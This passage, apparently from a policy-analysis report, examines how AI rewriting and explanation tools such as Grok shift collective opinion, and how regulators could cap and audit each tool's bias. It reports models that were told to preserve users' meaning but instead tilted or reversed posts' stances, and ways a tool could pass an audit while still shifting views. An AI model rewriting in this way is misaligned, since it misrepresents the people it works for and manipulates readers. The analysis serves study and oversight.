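The regulator might not need to collect the whole map in one place. Tian, Fontan and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical models for distributed social power perception in Friedkin-Johnsen influence networks*, show that people can work out their own social power, the weight of their innate opinion in the final average, by repeatedly exchanging estimates with their neighbours. Each person needs to know only their neighbours' stubbornness and the weights those neighbours give. People can solve the equation for network weights in the same local way. If everyone in the original group of three starts from a guess of 1/3, person 1's estimate moves through 0.667, 0.750, 0.833 and 0.854 towards 0.889. But each person must know how much weight their listeners give them, and Thompson and colleagues could not reliably detect any influence between friends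 on VKontakte.

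## What one AI provider can measure and certify

Equal limits don't require a map of who influences whom, but someone still has to check that each product stays within its limit. A provider can't observe its users' beliefs, but it can compare the text that enters its product with the text that comes out. This is easiest for tools that edit people's posts, because the user's draft serves as the baseline.

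*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) studies tools of this kind. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered a button that improved users' posts, but it has since withdrawn the button. X still has a button that makes its chatbot, Grok, explain a post to the reader.

### How far language models move a post

Tsirtsis and colleagues tested nine language models from five families on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and school uniforms. The models either turned an argument into a post or improved a post somebody had already written. The researchers instructed them to keep the user's voice and meaning. For each text, they worded the request three different ways and had the model answer each version five times.

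Five classifiers scored the opinion in each text. Each classifier turns the text into a list of numbers, compares it with the average for human-written texts on each side, and outputs a confidence score from 0 to 1 that the text is in favor. The final score is a weighted average of these five scores. On human-written texts with a known stance, the final score was correct about the side for 90% of the arguments and 87% of the posts.

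All nine models moved texts in a consistent direction on most topics. Gemma 3 12B moved posts towards "in favor" on every topic in the collection of posts except atheism. Models from different families had similar biases, so regulators can't count on one company's bias cancelling another's. Asking a model for its opinion is a poor substitute for the test, because the correlation between stated opinions and editing bias was only 0.41. On atheism, the models expressed a positive opinion but tended to edit posts against it.

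The main analysis leaves out rewrites that reversed the draft's stance, since few users would publish them. These reversals were common on some topics. According to the classifiers, Gemma turned 61% of the posts against feminism into posts in favor, and only 0.4% went the other way. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the test, the figures were 19% and 0.9%. A Ministral model rewrote one sarcastic post calling climate change a hoax as a call for climate action, which raised its score from 0.21 to 0.97.

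The scores measure the classifiers' confidence, so a score may rise only because a vague post became clearer. Clarity alone, however, would raise the scores of supporting posts and lower those of opposing posts, and the two effects would roughly cancel. The direction of the bias is therefore better established than its size, which a numerical limit depends on.

### From edited posts to a shifted population

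To estimate what such edits do to opinions, Tsirtsis and colleagues put a function f between speaker and listener in the Friedkin-Johnsen model:

x_i(t+1) = λ_i x_i(0) + (1 − λ_i) Σ_j W_ij f(x_j(t)).

Person j holds the opinion x_j, but other people perceive f(x_j). Without a tool, f(x) = x and the equation is the ordinary model.

The simplest tool pulls every expressed opinion part of the way towards a fixed neutral point ν:

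f(x) = m x + (1 − m) ν.

Here m, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of an opinion's distance from ν that remains after the edit. The effect is like giving everyone an extra neighbor who always holds the opinion ν. The one-off bias B is the average change the tool would make to people's innate opinions, before anyone has influenced anyone else. It equals (1 − m) times the distance from the average innate opinion to ν.

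If everyone has the same stubbornness and the same total influence on others, the final shift s in the average opinion satisfies

s = (1 − λ)(m s + B).

Listeners perceive a fraction m of the shift that has already happened, plus the bias B, and they give weight 1 − λ to what they perceive. Solving for s gives

s = (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) × B.

With λ = 0.3, m = 0.9, a neutral point of 0.8 and an average innate opinion of 0.5, the one-off bias B is (1 − 0.9) × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.03. The factor in front of B is 0.7 / 0.37 = 1.89, so the average opinion shifts by 0.057. A tool whose average edit is no larger than the population bound can therefore move average opinion almost twice as far as the bound allows. The network amplifies the bias whenever m(1 − λ) is larger than λ. For a given B, gentler tools have larger factors because they pass on more of the earlier shift, but with λ = 0.3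 the factor stays below 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33.

Tsirtsis and colleagues found larger ratios when they simulated part of the Twitter network, with about 81,000 users. They estimated f from Gemma's actual edits and let the tool edit every post by a randomly chosen 60% of users. On abortion, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the average one-off bias, depending on how stubborn users were and what opinions they started with. The shift itself was largest when the population was almost evenly split and the tool favored the minority.

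Under the formula's conditions, a ratio of 8.9 would require stubbornness of about 0.1 or less. On a real network, unequal influence can also raise the ratio. A tool that raises some posts and lowers others can do the same, because its one-off bias is close to zero and even a modest shift is a large multiple of it.

### The contract for a rewriting tool

A limit on the largest bias avoids this problem. The tool's contract has no assumption, and it guarantees that

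|f(x) − x| ≤ β for every opinion x from 0 to 1.

The opinions a reader perceives are then wrong by at most β on average, however the reader divides attention among friends. The reader gives them weight 1 − λ, so the tool pushes the reader by at most (1 − λ)β per step. The joint limit on pushes is λε, which gives

β ≤ λε / (1 − λ) = 0.3 × 0.03 / 0.7 ≈ 0.0129.

This follows from the equal-limit proof, so it holds for any influence matrix. It also holds no matter who uses the tool, because an unedited post has f(x) = x and meets the contract automatically. If stubbornness varies from person to person, λ must be the lowest stubbornness in the population.

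No larger β would be safe, because a tool that raises every post by 0.0129 brings the average shift up to 0.03. The contract is stricter than necessary for other tools. A tool that pulls posts towards 0.8 changes the most strongly opposed posts the most, so the contract permits it only if m is at least 0.984. In a population with an average innate opinion of 0.5, that tool would shift the average by only 0.011.

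Language models also give a different answer each time. Llama 3.1 8B moved one feminist post from 0.70 to 0.97, a shift about twenty times the permitted β, so a limit on every rewrite would probably rule out all current tools. A regulator could instead require the average change for drafts at each opinion x to stay within β. The same proof then bounds the expected shift, and random differences between rewrites largely cancel out in a large population where nobody has outsized influence.

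Huleihel and Refael give another reason to average. An audit that looks for the most easily influenced user can be misled by fake accounts that act more gullible than any real person. Similarly, a hostile tester could search for the one odd draft that a rewriting tool garbles.

### Why one overall average is not enough

A provider might go further and ask to be judged on a single average over all posts. That would be enough for the linear tool under the formula's conditions, because a one-off bias of zero leads to a shift of zero. But real tools are not linear, and their errors can cancel at first and then stop cancelling as opinions move.

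In an example population, half the people have an innate opinion of 0.2 and half 0.8. Everyone has stubbornness 0.3 and listens equally to everybody. The tool lowers posts below 0.3 by 0.05 and raises all other posts by 0.05. On the starting opinions, the changes average zero.

After one step, people have moved towards each other, to 0.41 and 0.59, as they would have without the tool. But now no post is below 0.3, so the tool raises all of them. The average shift is 0.035 at step 2, which breaks the bound of 0.03, and it eventually approaches 0.117. Separate tests on drafts at 0.2 and at 0.8 would have revealed the problem in advance, because the bias at each is 0.05, about four times the permitted β.

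A single average also depends on who uses the tool. If the tool raises opposing posts by 0.02 and lowers supporting ones by 0.02, the average change is zero in a test with equal numbers of each. But if opponents use the tool three times as often as supporters, the average change in edited posts is +0.01.

### What the test costs

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, gives a sample size that works however the changes are distributed. Each difference between output and draft lies between −1 and 1. For n independent differences, the probability that their mean is wrong by t or more is at most

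2 exp(−n t² / 2).

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, n has to be at least 2 ln(40) / 0.01², or about 74,000. This covers one topic and one distribution of drafts. Other tests cost more:

| What the test estimates, with 95% confidence | Independent samples |
| --- | --- |
| Average bias on one topic, to within 0.01 | 74,000 |
| Average bias on one topic, to within 0.005 | 295,000 |
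| Bias in each of ten bands of opinion, one topic, to within 0.01 | 1.2 million |
| Average bias on each of 13 topics, to within 0.01 | 1.6 million |

Even an error of 0.01 is large compared with a limit of 0.0129, so a provider could certify its tool only if the measured bias were below about 0.003. The more precise test in the second row would allow a measured bias of up to about 0.008.

A large company can afford to run a language model a million times, but finding enough drafts is harder. Each sample needs a new draft, because fifteen rewrites of one post show little about how the tool treats other posts. The largest topic in the data of Tsirtsis and colleagues has 1,568 texts. A platform has millions of drafts, but an outside auditor would have to get them from the platform.

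Hoeffding's inequality is also conservative. If the changes have a standard deviation of 0.2, the usual large-sample approximation needs only about 1,500 drafts for an error of 0.01. Neither method can establish a limit that holds for every rewrite. If 3,000 random rewrites all stay within a limit, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in a thousand would exceed it.

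Testing more drafts doesn't correct a systematic error in the scores. If the classifiers score polished prose 0.02 too high, a tool with no bias fails the test every time, and a tool with a bias of −0.02 passes. An accuracy of 87% in telling the two sides apart doesn't rule out errors of this size. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest involving human participants, which would help find such errors but make the test slower and more expensive.

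### From the text to the reader

The contract assumes that readers react to a change in a post's score as they would to an equal change in the writer's opinion. They might react more strongly, for instance because the tool has also made the post more engaging. If a 0.01 change in the score moves readers as much as a 0.02 change in the writer's opinion, the permitted β halves to 0.0064. Readers might instead react less strongly if a post sounds machine-written. A provider can't learn which is true by comparing texts, so it needs experiments on readers.

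The tool may also influence the writer's own views, as an opinionated language model did in earlier experiments that Tsirtsis and colleagues cite. Their model of opinion change leaves this effect out, so a full contract would need a separate limit on it.

Writers also decide which rewrites to publish. A tool could move each draft up or down by 0.05 with equal probability, so that its average bias is zero. If supporters publish the rewrite when it moves up and their own draft when it moves down, their published posts will be 0.025 above their drafts on average, nearly twice the permitted β. The provider should therefore compare drafts with published posts, which is possible if it also runs the platform.

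In an appendix, Tsirtsis and colleagues let behavior change during the simulation. People became less stubborn as the posts they read moved away from their innate opinions, and they used the tool less as their own opinions became more extreme. Tsirtsis and colleagues report that the average opinion moved furthest in the tool's direction when use was most flexible and stubbornness least flexible. They don't explain this result. One would expect the reverse, because flexible use means fewer edits and fixed stubbornness means more resistance.

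### One line in the instructions

A test result also applies only to the version the provider tested. To see how much a platform's design choices matter, Tsirtsis and colleagues audited X's explanation feature. They gave Grok the instructions that X has made public and had it explain 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. Grok explained each post five times, with three claims per explanation, which gave 1,170 claims. Another language model, GPT-5.4, judged which side each claim supported.

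When a post supported abortion rights, 35% of Grok's claims agreed with it and 10% opposed it. When a post opposed abortion, most of the claims agreed with it and only 4% opposed it. After accounting for repeated claims about the same post, Grok backed the post's side 24 percentage points more often when the post opposed abortion, with a 95% interval from 9 to 38.

X's instructions contain four guidelines, and the audit tested the effect of removing each one. The third is to provide truthful insights, "challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". Including it widened the gap by about 20 points, and the bias that remained without it was no longer statistically significant. The audit shows that a platform can change the bias a great deal by editing one sentence, without changing the model. But the posts date from 2016 and cover a single topic, so the audit doesn't measure Grok's bias in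 general.

A certificate therefore has to specify the exact model and instructions, and it expires when either changes. Grok could also search X and the web, so its explanations may change from one day to the next even if the company changes nothing. A provider would have to keep testing such a tool after release.

### When a post passes through several tools

If one company's tool edits a post and another company's tool explains it to the reader, their biases can add up. Write f_A and f_B for the two tools. Then

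|f_B(f_A(x)) − x| ≤ β_A + β_B.

If a post passes through three tools in a row, they have to share the 0.0129, which leaves 0.0043 each. Tools that handle different posts don't have to share it, just as separate feeds don't have to share a limit on their lean. A regulator who doesn't know how many tools a post passes through has to plan for the longest chain. The second company also has to test its tool on text that other AI systems have edited, since a test on human drafts doesn't cover that input.

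The contract makes it easier to attribute a shift to a company. The alternative, asking what would have happened without each tool, can attribute more than the total shift to the companies. Suppose tool A raises a post from 0.45 to 0.50, and tool B raises posts by 0.10 only if they are at 0.50 or above. The post ends at 0.60, a total change of 0.15. Without A, the post would not have moved, so A seems responsible for 0.15. Without B, it would have moved by 0.05, so B seems responsible for 0.10. The two shares add up to 0.25.

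Comparing each tool's output with its own input gives 0.05 for A and 0.10 for B, which add up to exactly 0.15. Both tools exceed their limits, and each company could have found this in its own logs.

Attribution is harder when one company supplies the model and another writes the instructions. In one experiment, Tsirtsis and colleagues gave Gemma increasingly forceful instructions to support conservative views, and its bias in favor of abortion weakened and eventually reversed. A model that meets the limit with neutral instructions may therefore exceed it in another company's product, so it makes sense to hold the company that assembles the final product to the limit.

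### When one provider breaks its contract

If one of the three chained tools has a bias of 0.02 instead of 0.0043, the total is 0.0286 and the average shift can approach 0.067. The population bound then fails even though the other two companies have kept their contracts. People's contracts no longer guarantee anything, because they assume a joint push of at most 0.009 and the actual push may be 0.02.

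The damage is still limited, since the shift can't exceed 2.33 times the total bias. If the regulator has the faulty tool switched off when the shift is 0.067, the shift falls below 0.03 after five steps, and the other two companies can carry on as before.

A wrong estimate of stubbornness affects every company's limit. If the true value is 0.2, the permitted total bias is 0.0075 instead of 0.0129, so all three companies need lower limits.

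### What European law requires

European Union law doesn't appear to set such a limit. The AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a code of practice describes how to fulfil them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the code isn't legally binding, but the European Commission and the EU's AI Board accept it as an adequate way to show compliance.

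The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, available from the Future of Life Institute, names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. It defines this risk as enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" among large populations or important decision-makers. Signatories must evaluate their models for this risk, define measurable risk tiers, include a safety margin and monitor the model after release.

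But each provider defines its own tiers by what the model is capable of, whereas β limits what a product does to people's posts. The chapter mentions quantitative safety guarantees only as one of several possible measures. It lists interactions with other AI systems as a source of risk but sets no combined limit for several providers. A tool that tilts posts without anyone intending it may also not count as "strategic".

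Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that biased editing is problematic but legal. Their analysis is partly out of date because they describe the AI Act as not yet in force. According to the Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models, including those on harmful manipulation, from 2 August 2026. Tsirtsis and colleagues also don't discuss the code's definition of harmful manipulation, which gives a regulator somewhat stronger grounds to act than their analysis suggests. Still, a duty to assess and reduce a risk is much weaker than a numerical limit.

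Other European rules come no closer:

- The AI Act treats systems as high-risk if their intended purpose is to influence elections or voting. A tool for polishing posts has no such purpose, and the rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027.
- AI-written text on matters of public interest needs a label only if no human has reviewed it or taken editorial control, as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes transparency on AI content with landmark labelling Code* explains. A label also doesn't reveal how far the tool moved the opinion.
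- The Digital Services Act obliges very large platforms to assess and reduce risks to civic discourse and elections. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that judges would count biased edits among these risks.
- The AI Act's newest ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers sexual images made without consent and child abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

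The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code requires each provider to assign four roles within the company: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. A provider could use these roles to decide who signs a certificate for its rewriting tool. The roles don't determine how several providers should divide a limit or the blame for exceeding it.

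The code's approach to manipulation is still developing. EPD's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) criticizes the code's language on democratic processes as too abstract to act on, and asks for a list of concrete threats, such as AI-generated messages that discourage people from voting. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that in July 2026 the code's signatories and the Commission's AI Office discussed how information on real-world use could support monitoring after release. For a rewriting tool, the most useful information would be users' drafts alongside the posts they published.
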